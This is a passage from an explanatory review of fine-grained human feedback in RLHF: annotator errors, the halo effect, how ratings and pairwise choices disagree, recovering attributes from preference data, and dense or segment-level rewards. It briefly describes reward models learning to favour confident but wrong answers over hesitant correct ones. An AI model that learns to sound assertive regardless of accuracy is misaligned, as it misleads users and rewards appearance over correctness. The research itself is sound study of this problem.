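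The researchers' own figures are rough because their 300 examples covered five sets of instructions, or about 60 outputs each. The difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is therefore two or three outputs. Cautious outputs also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer facts that could be wrong. But neither problem comes close to explaining why crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of the assertive outputs when the researchers found them in 24.6%.

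More assertive answers also tended to get higher overall scores. The correlation was 0.68 for assertiveness and 0.53 for complexity, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation doesn't show whether assertiveness raises scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The hidden instructions don't settle this, because telling the models to be cautious raised their refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and refusals lower scores by themselves.

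A reward model trained on such verdicts could easily learn to favour confident wrong answers over hesitant correct ones. Hosking and colleagues found some evidence of this. At the same level of overall quality, people rated Meta's Llama 2, trained with RLHF, as more assertive than Cohere's Command, trained on preference scores by a different method. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differed in other ways.

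In terms of Xing's theory of limited attention, these annotators had an attention multiplier close to zero for many factual errors. They missed these errors even though the researchers had asked them to look for them, so asking about facts directly didn't solve the problem.

### Separate labels leak into each other

An attention check in the first experiment revealed another weakness of fine-grained feedback. Some pairs contained one output that answered the request and one that the same model had written for a different request. A product description is irrelevant to someone who asked for a news summary, but its facts are no more likely to be wrong than usual.

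The crowdworkers rated the mismatched output lower more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They correctly marked it as irrelevant and inconsistent with the request, and left their marks for repetition, refusal and formatting unchanged, which was also correct. But they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradiction, which don't depend on the request. The instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request and, where possible, to judge each criterion separately.

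Psychologists call this the halo effect, in which a general impression of something, good or bad, affects people's judgments of its particular qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect the crowdworkers quickly decided that an output was bad and then expected to find more errors in it. In the bicycle example, an annotator who dislikes guide B's hurried narration might also mark down its picture, even though that picture is the better one.

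The halo effect makes separate labels less informative, and the simplified guides from the previous section give a sense of how much. There, an accurate answer to "Which picture is better?" carried 1 bit of information, and the overall label carried only 0.19 bits about the picture. Suppose the annotator compares the pictures half the time and otherwise names the guide they prefer overall, which has the better picture ¾ of the time. The answer is then right with probability ½ × 1 + ½ × ¾ = 0.875, and it carries 1 − H(0.875), or about 0.46 bits. A halo this strong removes more than half of the information, but the answer still gives more information about the picture than the overall label does.

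Asking annotators about particular errors also affects their overall verdict. People who marked errors before giving an overall score gave scores that correlated more strongly with almost every error type than the other group's scores did. A developer who asks for reasons first will therefore collect different verdicts. These may be better if the questions remind people to check facts, or worse if the list of errors leaves out something important.

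Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, more examples and trained annotators could reduce the halo effect. But training won't make every attribute easy to judge, and image annotators are sometimes unsure about single attributes too.

### Ratings and choices often disagree

If people had a fixed opinion of each output, their ratings and choices would agree, apart from some noise. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested this on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen people rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and either picked the better one or called them equal. Four people judged each item, and the main analysis combined the judgments of three.

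The researchers converted the ratings into choices, so that the answer with the higher rating won and equal ratings counted as a tie. For each pair, they defined consistency as

C = 1 if the converted ratings and the direct choice give the same result, and C = 0 otherwise,

where the result can be the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The average of C was 40.6%, which means that the two formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. When GPT-3.5-Turbo did the same two tasks on 42,000 pairs, they disagreed on 58%.

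A disagreement rate of nearly 60% sounds as if people usually reversed their verdicts. The full results for the human annotators show otherwise:

| Converted ratings compared with direct choices | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners in only one pair in seven. But when both produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time, compared with the half expected by chance.

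Some of this disagreement would exist whatever the format, because different people did the rating and the choosing, and people disagree even when they answer the same question. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choice with the majority choice of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, agreement was 62.7%. By the same scoring, agreement between ratings and choices is 63.1% (40.6% plus half of 45.0%).

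Judgments differed about as much between formats as between annotators. The two figures aren't perfectly comparable, because combining three people's judgments should remove some noise, so agreement between the formats should have been higher if format made no difference. But we can't tell from the 59.4% figure how much of the disagreement comes from the format.

#### What people gave as their reasons

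Some annotators' written explanations suggest that people look for different things when they compare answers than when they rate them one at a time. One request was for a fill-in-the-blank question with a long list of rules, including a word limit, and neither answer followed the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers with each other preferred the second, one of them because it "manages to make a riddle out of it" while the first was boring. People who rated each answer separately compared it with the instructions, and they scored the first answer 4 and the second 2, mainly because the second broke so many rules. The researchers selected this example, so it illustrates a possible cause without showing how common it is.

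#### An effect on which model looks better

The researchers got better evidence that format matters by training two reward models, one on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and the other on its choices. Each model picked the best of 64 answers from Alpaca-7B, and people judged these picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

When people chose directly between answers, Alpaca's won 33.9% of the time without selection by a reward model, 39.2% with selection by the ratings-trained model, and 45.1% with selection by the choice-trained one. When people rated the answers instead, the ratings-trained model raised the win rate by 5 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3, so the choice-trained model's clear lead disappeared. Random disagreement between annotators would make every result noisier, but it probably wouldn't remove one model's advantage and leave the other's gain almost unchanged.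 A developer who both trains and tests with pairwise comparisons may therefore overestimate how much the training has improved the model in other respects.

### Why the format changes the weights

Well before developers trained chatbots on human choices, psychologists had found that how people express a preference can change the preference. Two of their findings bear directly on pairwise comparisons, but neither comes from studies of AI outputs, so applying them here takes some extrapolation.

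#### The prominence effect

When people choose between options, they give extra weight to the attribute they consider most important. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, called this the prominence effect. In one of their experiments, people chose between two road-safety programmes. The first would limit casualties to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the second to 570 at a cost of $12 million. About two thirds chose the first.

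Other participants did a task called matching, in which they saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Someone who says the first programme would have to cost $40 million to be as attractive as the second must prefer the second when the first costs $55 million. Fewer than one in twenty answers implied a preference for the safer programme.

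When people choose between two options, they can decide simply because one saves more lives. Matching makes them work out how much money the extra lives are worth to them, so cost has more influence. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports later experiments in which ratings favoured the most important attribute less than choices did but more than matching did.

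Because of the prominence effect, the conjoint analysis described in the previous section may not show how people would trade one part of an output off against another, even if the regression is accurate. If a regression on many choices shows that steps count twice as much as pictures, that is their relative weight when people choose. The same people might give pictures more weight if they had to say how much sharper a picture would need to be to make up for a missing step.

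#### Judging side by side or one at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied cases in which people prefer one option when they see both side by side (joint evaluation) but value the other more when they see each alone (separate evaluation). He argues that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison, so people who see an option alone rely on the attributes that are easy to judge, even if others matter more.

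An experiment in Hsee (1998) used two sets of dinnerware. One had 24 intact pieces, and the other had the same 24 plus seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw only one set judged the 24-piece set more favourably, while people who saw both judged the larger set more favourably. Someone looking at a single set may not know whether 24 pieces is a lot, but a broken plate is obviously bad. Someone looking at both can see that the larger set contains everything in the smaller one and more.

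Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) reviewed many studies with reversals of this kind. The effect doesn't depend on asking for a different type of answer. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* varied how people saw two gambles and how they responded, either by choosing one to play or by setting a selling price. With both types of response, people's preferences followed the way they had seen the gambles. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect for AI outputs. Ratings of two answers side by side disagreed with separate ratings on 58% of pairs, although both tasks used the same seven-point scale. Like their main result, this one includes ordinary disagreement between people.

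Joint evaluation gives pairwise comparisons an advantage. An annotator who reads only guide B may not notice a missing step, but the gap is much easier to see with guide A alongside. This doesn't help with errors that both outputs share. If both guides give the same wrong tyre pressure, comparing them doesn't draw attention to it.

### Recovering attributes from existing choices

Even if annotators never state their reasons, their choices may reveal them. A developer with half a million comparisons could look for what the chosen outputs have in common without taking more of the annotators' time. If this worked well, overall labels would lose much less information than they appear to. Conjoint analysis can find these patterns only when someone has recorded the attributes of every output, but newer methods extract attributes from the numbers that language models use to represent text.

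#### Splitting preferences into directions

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) start from how a reward model scores an output. The model first turns the output into a vector φ, which is a list of 2,048 numbers in the smaller of their two reward models. The final layer then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The weights form a vector w, which is a direction in the same space, and outputs score higher the further they lie in that direction. Ordinary training finds one such direction, while Luo and colleagues look for many.

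For each pair, they compute the difference

z = φ(chosen) − φ(rejected).

They did this for about 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT models, and then applied principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which the differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate scoring rule.

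The directions PCA finds come without names, so the researchers tested the first 100 on comparisons that already had attribute labels to find out what they capture. The table compares the accuracy of the best direction for each attribute with that of a single score trained on all the same data.

| Attribute | Single score | Best of 100 directions |
|---|---|---|
| Humour and entertainment | 69.0% | 96.4% |
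| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% |
| Creative language | 81.7% | 88.5% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Picking the best of 100 directions inflates the score, since one of them may do well by luck. But luck alone doesn't explain the high scores for humour and storytelling, because each test had over 80 examples, and the best of 100 coin-tossing rules would typically get only about 64% on a test of that size. The directions don't correspond neatly to attributes, though. One did best on humour and tied for best on user-friendliness, and another did best on both storytelling and creative language.

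The method can also combine the directions to suit a new user or attribute. It tests each direction on a few labelled examples and weights it in proportion to e^(−loss), so directions that predict those examples well count for more. With five examples per attribute, average accuracy was 90.0%, compared with 71.4% for the single score.

It is tempting to conclude that the overall labels contained people's separate preferences all along, but there are two reasons for doubt. The first is mathematical. PCA works from the average of z zᵀ, a table of how the coordinates of the differences vary together. Swapping the chosen and rejected outputs in a pair turns z into −z, and

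(−z)(−z)ᵀ = z zᵀ,

so the table doesn't change. Annotators' choices can affect the directions only through the average difference between chosen and rejected outputs, which PCA normally subtracts at the start. Unless that average is large, the directions would be almost the same if annotators had chosen by tossing coins. They mostly describe how outputs differ, not what people liked about them.

The other reason comes from an experiment in which the researchers replaced the PCA directions with random ones and weighted those using the same five examples. Average accuracy was 84.8%, which is nearly three quarters of the gain. Much of the information about each attribute must therefore have come from the five new labels and the model's existing representation of text. But with vectors from an ordinary chat model instead of a reward model, random directions reached only 63.0%, below the single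 score's 74.6% and PCA's 79.6%. PCA does find useful directions, but a developer still needs attribute labels to know how to weight them.

#### Naming what the chosen outputs share

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, which first appeared in 2025, aim for descriptions that people can read. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model converts outputs A and B into vectors, and the method subtracts one from the other.
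2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a few items on a fixed list of features. The list has 32 features, of which about four are active for any one pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the outputs, for example "uses emojis". A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs. The researchers keep it only if the results match the feature better than chance.
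4. A logistic regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that an output wins, holding the difference in length constant.

Annotators' choices are used only in the last step. The first three steps show which preferences a dataset could reveal, given how its outputs differ. For example, if the pictures in every pair are equally sharp, collecting more choices won't show whether people like sharp pictures.

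On average across seven datasets, 19.6 of the autoencoder's 32 features had descriptions that passed the check, compared with 4.9 of 32 with PCA.

The features also predicted choices fairly well. The researchers measured how often a model scores a random pair that A won above a random pair that B won, so chance is 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 and a full reward model 0.766. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, but this ranged from 93% on votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to 30% on HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness.

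Some of the results would be hard to guess from the labels alone. On LMArena, refusing a request lowered an output's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, while headings, lists and bold text raised it by 19 points. Flippant jokes made an output more likely to win on Reddit but less likely to win on HH-RLHF, so a developer who pools the two datasets trains on conflicting preferences.

#### A correlate is not always a reason

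Movva and colleagues also found that on Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an output's chance of winning by 34 points. The annotators seem to have been rejecting irrelevant advice, because when the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the request. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left-leaning.

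The difference matters for training because a reward model that learns "sustainability is bad" would predict this dataset well, but would wrongly penalise a good answer to someone who asks how to reduce their carbon emissions. The regression can't rule this out, just as conjoint analysis can't when attributes are unrecorded. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be sure their features cause people's choices.

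Some annotators had written down why they chose an output, which allowed a partial check. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features active in each pair, and 60.4% matched at least one. When it compared them with four random inactive features instead, 33.3% still matched. The method therefore recovers some of the reasons people give, but many of the matches could be due to chance, and about 40% of the explanations matched no active feature. The explanations are also an imperfect standard, since people often describe their own reasoning inaccurately.

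Other methods have the same limitation. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds sparse features into the reward model and labels them positive or negative according to whether they correlate with people's choices. One positive feature concerns privacy and respectful communication. This description tells us which texts activate the feature, but it doesn't show that annotators chose those texts for their ethics.

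*Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) divides a reward model into 20 "experts", small sub-models that each handle some of the comparisons. On a large collection of real preference data, the model predicted choices with 83.8% accuracy, against 60.4% for the method of Movva and colleagues, and its descriptions also fitted better (0.38 against 0.21, where 1 would be perfect). But one expert's description, that the user "asks for advice, feedback, or discussion" about a personal, professional or academic challenge, gives a type of request rather than a reason for preferring one answer. The paper also notes that nobody knows the true breakdown of real preference data, so a recovered breakdown can't be checked against it.

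A developer could run such a check by putting a sharper picture into guide A, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking new annotators to compare the guides again. If more of them choose A than before, sharpness affects their choices. But this requires new judgments, which recovering attributes from old labels was meant to avoid.

#### Useful without being a reason

A feature that only correlates with votes can still help a developer find bad labels. On LMArena, the outputs that lost votes for refusing had often correctly refused a harmful request, while the winning output complied. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where chance is 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. The labels needed correcting whether voters had disliked the refusals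 themselves or their preachy tone.

The method is less useful for studying the factual errors that crowdworkers missed. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because the vectors they used are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Better vectors might fix that, but analyzing annotators' choices can't show how much they would have minded an error they never noticed.

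## Training experiments that mark where in a text the error lies

A developer can ask people to mark the bad sentence instead of inferring their reasons from past choices. Whether the marks improve the model depends on how the developer uses them in training, because reinforcement learning already has methods for estimating which words led to a reward.

### One reward at the end or one per sentence

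A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each token the model wrote, so it needs a signal for each one. An overall reward is given only at the last token, while a dense reward gives a number at the end of each segment.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, combine several dense rewards in one formula. The reward for token t is

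r(t) = Σₖ Σⱼ [t ends segment j of type k] × wₖ × Rₖ(j) − β × log(P(t) / P₀(t)).

Each reward model Rₖ detects one type of error and has its own segment size. The square bracket equals 1 if t is the last token of a segment and 0 otherwise, so the segment's score, multiplied by the weight wₖ, is added only at that token. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, where P(t) is the token's probability under the policy model and P₀(t) is its probability under the starting model. With one reward model and one segment that covers the whole answer, the formula gives the ordinary overall reward.

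Suppose a user asks how hard to pump up a road bike's tyres, and the model answers in three sentences. The first says to look for the pressure range printed on the tyre, the second says that most road tyres need 20 psi, and the third says to check the pressure with a gauge. The second is wrong because 20 psi is far too low. Wu and colleagues' reward models for relevance and facts give +1 to a segment without an error and −1 to a segment with one, and their usual weights are 0.3 and 0.5 respectively. Another model scores completeness once, at the end of the answer, with a weight of 0.3. If we leave out the penalty for drifting and assume a completeness score of 0.5, the rewards are as follows.

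| Sentence | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Printed range | +0.30 | +0.50 | | 0.80 |
| 2. Wrong pressure | +0.30 | −0.50 | | −0.20 |
| 3. Gauge | +0.30 | +0.50 | +0.15 | 0.95 |

They add up to 1.55. To compare the schemes, suppose an overall reward model also scores the answer at 1.55 but assigns the whole reward to the last token.

The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a separate network called the value model to predict how much reward is still to come, and makes tokens more likely when the result exceeds the prediction. Suppose answers to this question usually earn 0.6, 0.6 and 0.75 for their three sentences, or 1.95 in all. With dense rewards, the three sentences differ from the prediction by +0.2, −0.8 and +0.2. With the overall reward, the only difference is −0.4 at the end.

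PPO passes part of each surprise back to earlier tokens, since an early word may have caused a late result. The part shrinks by a factor λ with every token. Wu and colleagues tried several values and settled on 0.95 for dense rewards and 0.99 for the overall reward. If each sentence has 20 tokens, the last token of each one receives this signal:

| Sentence | Dense rewards | Overall reward |
|---|---|---|
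| 1. Printed range | −0.06 | −0.27 |
| 2. Wrong pressure | −0.73 | −0.33 |
| 3. Gauge | +0.20 | −0.40 |

The overall reward makes all three sentences less likely and penalizes the correct last sentence most. Dense rewards instead place nearly all of the penalty on the incorrect pressure.

The overall reward's mistakes tend to average out over thousands of answers, because advice about gauges also appears in answers that score well, but this takes more samples. The value model can also help. If it learns to lower its forecast as soon as "20 psi" appears, the prediction error falls on the right sentence even though the reward still comes at the end. Marks on sentences therefore directly provide information that PPO otherwise has to estimate.

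### The same scorer, once or after every sentence

Wu and colleagues' first experiment tested where in a text to place the reward, without any new human labels. They trained GPT-2 large, a model from 2019, to continue web text without toxic language, using prompts that tend to provoke it. Perspective, a toxicity detector trained on millions of human-labelled examples, rated the text from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic).

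In one version of the training, Perspective scored the finished continuation, and the reward was 1 minus its toxicity. In the other, it scored the text after every sentence, and each sentence's reward was

toxicity of the text before the sentence − toxicity of the text including it.

When you add these differences up, everything cancels except the toxicity at the start and at the end. The total therefore equals the overall reward, apart from a constant, and only the timing of the reward differs.

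| Training | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward per continuation | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| One reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

The toxicity figure is the score of the most toxic of four continuations, averaged over the test prompts. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger GPT-2 model, and lower values suggest more fluent writing. Rewarding each sentence separately reduced toxicity nearly twice as much as giving one reward per continuation, with almost no loss of fluency. It also reduced toxicity faster during training.

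Wu and colleagues tuned the two versions separately and ended up with a drift penalty β of 0.3 for the overall reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards. They also found that a lower β reduces toxicity but makes the text less fluent. The sentence rewards did better on both toxicity and fluency, which a lower β alone wouldn't explain.

Some of the improvement may also come from wording that Perspective misses, because training and grading both relied on that detector. The experiment tested only continuations of at most 48 tokens, or a few sentences. The method also needs a scorer that works on unfinished text. A toxicity detector does, but a reward model trained on choices between finished answers may not.

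### Three kinds of error, marked by people

For their second experiment, Wu and colleagues collected new human labels. The policy model was T5-large, another small model by later standards, first trained on 1,000 human-written answers to use Wikipedia passages to answer ambiguous factual questions. Crowdworkers then marked the errors in about 2,850 of its answers to other questions.

Two people rarely marked exactly the same words as errors. They agreed much better on whether a stretch of text contained an error, so the researchers gave each error type a fixed segment size.

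| Error type | Segment | Agreement between annotators | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | 83% | 69.6% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% | 70.9% |

The accuracy for facts is less impressive than it looks, because about 68% of the sentences in that model's training data had no factual error. Always guessing "no error" would have been right about that often.

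Unlike the other two models, the completeness model was trained on pairwise comparisons, which a program made from annotators' corrections. The annotators had rewritten each faulty answer, and the program worked out which passage sentences the corrected version drew on. It then sampled four new answers, checked which of those sentences each one covered, and paired better answers with worse ones. One of the three "fine-grained" rewards was a single score for the whole answer, learned from 6,821 pairs.

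For the comparison method, the same crowdworkers made ordinary choices between answers, which took them about as long as marking errors and produced 14,981 pairs without ties. The reward model trained on these pairs predicted only 57.2% of choices correctly, compared with 70.9% for completeness. Wu and colleagues take the gap as a sign that overall quality is more ambiguous than a specific kind of error. That may be true, but a program's rule is also easier to learn than the judgments of people who disagree with one another. The fine-grained method was also tested against a weak baseline, since 57% accuracy is barely better than chance.

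#### What improved

The reward models themselves gave these scores to answers on the test set:

| Training | Segments without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written examples only | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 |
| Plus overall choices | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 |
| Plus fine-grained feedback | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |

This comparison favours the fine-grained method because its policy model was trained to score highly on these same reward models. But human annotators also marked errors in answers to 200 test questions, and they found the fewest in answers from the model trained with fine-grained feedback. Training on overall choices reduced factual errors but made the answers less relevant.

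People also compared the answers to 200 questions for completeness. They preferred the fine-grained version in 19.5% of cases (39) and the other in 9.5% (19), with 71% ties. A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 80 tries.

The result was less clear when people judged overall quality. Across 200 questions, the fine-grained version won 61 times (30.5%), lost 49 times (24.5%) and tied 90 times (45%). If each version were equally likely to win each of the 110 decided cases, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p ≈ 0.29). The 95% interval for the difference between the win and loss rates runs from about −4 to +16 percentage points. People may have slightly preferred the fine-grained version overall, but 200 questions are too few to tell.

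Even the clear improvements don't show that marking where the errors were helped, because the fine-grained method had different labels from the rival method, three attributes instead of one score, and rewards at more points in the text. Wu and colleagues didn't include a version that gave the relevance and fact scores once, at the end of the answer. That version would have separated the effect of location from the effect of naming the error.

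#### What each reward contributed

They did remove one reward model at a time, this time measuring the results on a separate development set.

| Reward models | Without a relevance error | Without a factual error | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
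| No completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

The policy model copied long stretches from the passages when it was trained without the relevance reward, so its answers were very complete but mostly irrelevant. Without the fact reward, it gave short answers, ignored the passages and made things up.

Changing the weights had a similar effect. When the researchers lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the others fixed, the share of sentences without a factual error rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of segments without a relevance error fell from 64% to 43%. Average length grew from 75 to 110. An annotator who picks one of two answers makes this trade-off without recording it. With separate rewards, the developer has to set it through the weights and can change it without collecting new labels.

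### Marked passages as instructions for a rewrite

A model can also use marks on bad sentences to decide what to rewrite. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to highlight passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and explain why. The same model then fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each training pair consisted of one version and the next, with the later version as the chosen output.

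Pairs like these concentrate the training signal on the sentence with the error, without a dense reward. DPO's loss depends on the difference between a sum over the chosen output's tokens and a sum over the rejected output's tokens. If only the second sentence differs, every token before it has the same context and the same probability in both versions, so those terms cancel exactly. The tokens after it are also identical but follow different text, so their terms cancel only roughly, and the remaining difference comes mostly from the second sentence.

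The researchers trained a Llama model on several kinds of pairs, and four people compared the results on 40 new requests. The researchers then calculated Elo scores from the 263 comparisons. The Llama model without this training scored 1383.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo score |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' choices between two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| Original, and a version with the first disliked passage fixed | 277 | 1525 |
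| Original, and the fully rewritten version | 277 | 1612 |
| Each version and the next, a sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Each version and the next, all of them | 1,303 | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points, 1634 against 1465, corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The 95% interval for that lead is wide but excludes zero, running from 4 to 247 points.

Location probably doesn't explain much of this lead. Training on pairs that isolate each edit scored 1620, almost the same as the 1612 from an equal number of pairs that combine all the edits. The larger change was in the text itself, because the chosen output in the rewrites is an answer improved by someone's criticism, whereas in ordinary choices it is the better of two answers the model happened to write.

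CH-Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they did no run in which the Llama model looked for faults on its own, so we don't know how much the human marks contributed. Annotators hardly ever highlighted the same passages, although their choices between answers agreed moderately well. The researchers point out that nobody had to mark every fault, so two people could mark different ones without disagreeing.

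### Scores for every sentence and every quality

Scoring each sentence of each answer on several attributes is tedious for people, and developers increasingly give such work to a language model. In *Text2Grad* (2025), for example, GPT-4o marks up to two good and two poor phrases in a summary. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4 score every sentence from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. When five people checked a sample of 500 items, the majority accepted between 85% (completeness) and 99% (safety) of the scores, depending on the attribute.

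The method combines a sentence's five scores into one weighted score s, with the largest weights on correctness (0.4) and helpfulness (0.3). It then pairs sentences from the chosen output with sentences from the rejected one and minimises

loss = −Σₖ log σ(β × s⁺ₖ × L⁺ₖ − β × s⁻ₖ × L⁻ₖ).

L is the log ratio that DPO uses, computed for a single sentence instead of the whole output. The plus sign marks the chosen output and the minus sign the rejected one. Ordinary DPO adds up L over all sentences with equal weight.

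Before pairing sentences, the method keeps the same number from each answer, which is the number in the shorter one. It takes the highest-scoring sentences from the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring sentences from the rejected answer. If the chosen answer has three sentences that score 4, 1 and 3, and the rejected answer has two, the method keeps the 4 and the 3. Training then no longer makes the weak sentence more likely just because the rest of the answer was good. This corrects the fault described earlier, in which a label for guide A also favours A's blurred picture. But if both answers have three sentences, the method keeps them all, including the weak one.

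In the rejected output, the formula gives higher-scoring sentences larger weights, and the minus sign means that training pushes their probability down. Among the rejected sentences that the selection step keeps, the better ones are therefore pushed down more strongly, although Li and colleagues describe the opposite. Only the selection step protects good sentences in a rejected answer, and it does so only if that answer is the longer one.

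Li and colleagues tested the method on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests for which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer. They also ran a version that scored sentences for helpfulness alone, which helps separate the effect of location from the effect of the other attributes.

| Starting model | DPO | Sentence scores, helpfulness only | Sentence scores, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
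| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 29.4% | 29.8% | 30.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 25.9% | 26.7% | 27.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on examples only | 3.7% | not tested | 6.9% |

The reported uncertainty in the first two rows is about 2 points either way, so neither step shows a reliable gain there. The improvement in the last row is well outside the uncertainty. That model had no earlier training on preferences, so it probably had more left to learn. Without a result for the middle version, though, we can't tell whether location or the extra attributes caused the improvement.

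### Spreading one score over the text without new labels

If placement alone can help, as the toxicity experiment suggests, a developer might keep the overall labels and have software divide the reward. *RED* (2024) does this with an existing reward model. It reads off the model's score after every token and gives each token the change it caused:

reward for token t = score of the text up to t − score of the text up to the token before.

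This is the calculation Wu and colleagues used for toxicity, with tokens in place of sentences and a reward model in place of Perspective. The changes in score again add up to the overall score. The calculation requires no new labels or further training of the reward model.

The weak point is the score for unfinished text. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) trained ordinary reward models of seven sizes and types on choices between complete answers, then had them pick the better answer from only the first half of each. They were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% on complete answers. The ordinary loss uses only the score at the last token, so training gives the earlier scores no meaning, and changes between them are mostly noise.

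Nikulkov's remedy adds two penalties to the loss. One grows with the squared difference between the score at each token and the final score, and the other with the squared difference between neighbouring scores. Together they push the score at each point towards the average final score of answers that share the text up to that point. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to 88.9% for the largest model, and accuracy on complete answers did not fall. In one example, the model scored a list of Fibonacci numbers that had 10 in place of 8. Its score dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed, while the ordinary reward model's scores fluctuated throughout.

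#### Finding the right size of segment

*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead builds the division into the reward model. The model scores each segment, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses the average of these scores as the score of the whole answer. Overall labels constrain only the average, but the same kinds of phrases appear in many answers, so training can estimate their separate values, as it did for the moments in Christiano and colleagues' robot clips.

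Yin and colleagues find the segments by measuring how unsure a language model is about each next token. Uncertainty is usually high at the start of a phrase and low inside it, so they start a new segment wherever it passes a threshold. They compared these segments with pieces of text of other sizes by training the small model Phi-3-mini. The figures are win rates as judged by GPT-4 models, corrected for length on AlpacaEval, another set of user requests.

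| Where the reward goes | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 18.9% | 25.1% |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 31.3% |
| Sentences | 25.6% | 32.8% |
| Phrase-like segments | 31.1% | 34.0% |
| Tokens | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| Phrase-like segments, scored by the whole-answer reward model | 14.4% | 11.1% |

The last row supports Nikulkov's finding. When an ordinary reward model scored unfinished answers, training left Phi-3-mini worse than before.

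Rewards for phrase-like segments did best, while rewards for sentences or tokens had no consistent advantage over one overall reward. However, token rewards beat the overall reward on both tests when the researchers started from two other models. The advantage of segments also depends on adjusting their rewards for position in the answer, because PPO needs rewards on a standard scale and typical segment rewards vary with position. When Yin and colleagues skipped this adjustment, the AlpacaEval result fell from 31.1% to 19.6%, well below the result for the overall reward. Someone who tried dense rewards without it could easily conclude that they don't work.

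In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that very fine-grained rewards can do harm, because dividing an overall label among single tokens can magnify the label's noise. The label is a noisy record of people's judgments about sentences, such as whether a claim is right or a refusal appropriate. The method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the reward model's score changes, and gives each sentence a share of the total based on those changes. A small network then divides each share among the sentence's tokens.

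With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the resulting model beat one trained on the overall reward by 53% to 36.5%. It also beat SCAR, a method that estimates each token's contribution directly, by a smaller margin of 48% to 43%. In stress tests with larger training steps, using only token rewards was more likely to destabilise training early on, as Chen and colleagues expected.

In a run that stays stable, however, the token stage seems to have added more to the quality of the answers than the sentence stage. The full method beat a version with only the sentence stage by 54.5% to 35.4%, and a version with only the token stage by 48.6% to 41.6%. Sentence rewards may be useful mainly because they make a failed run less likely.

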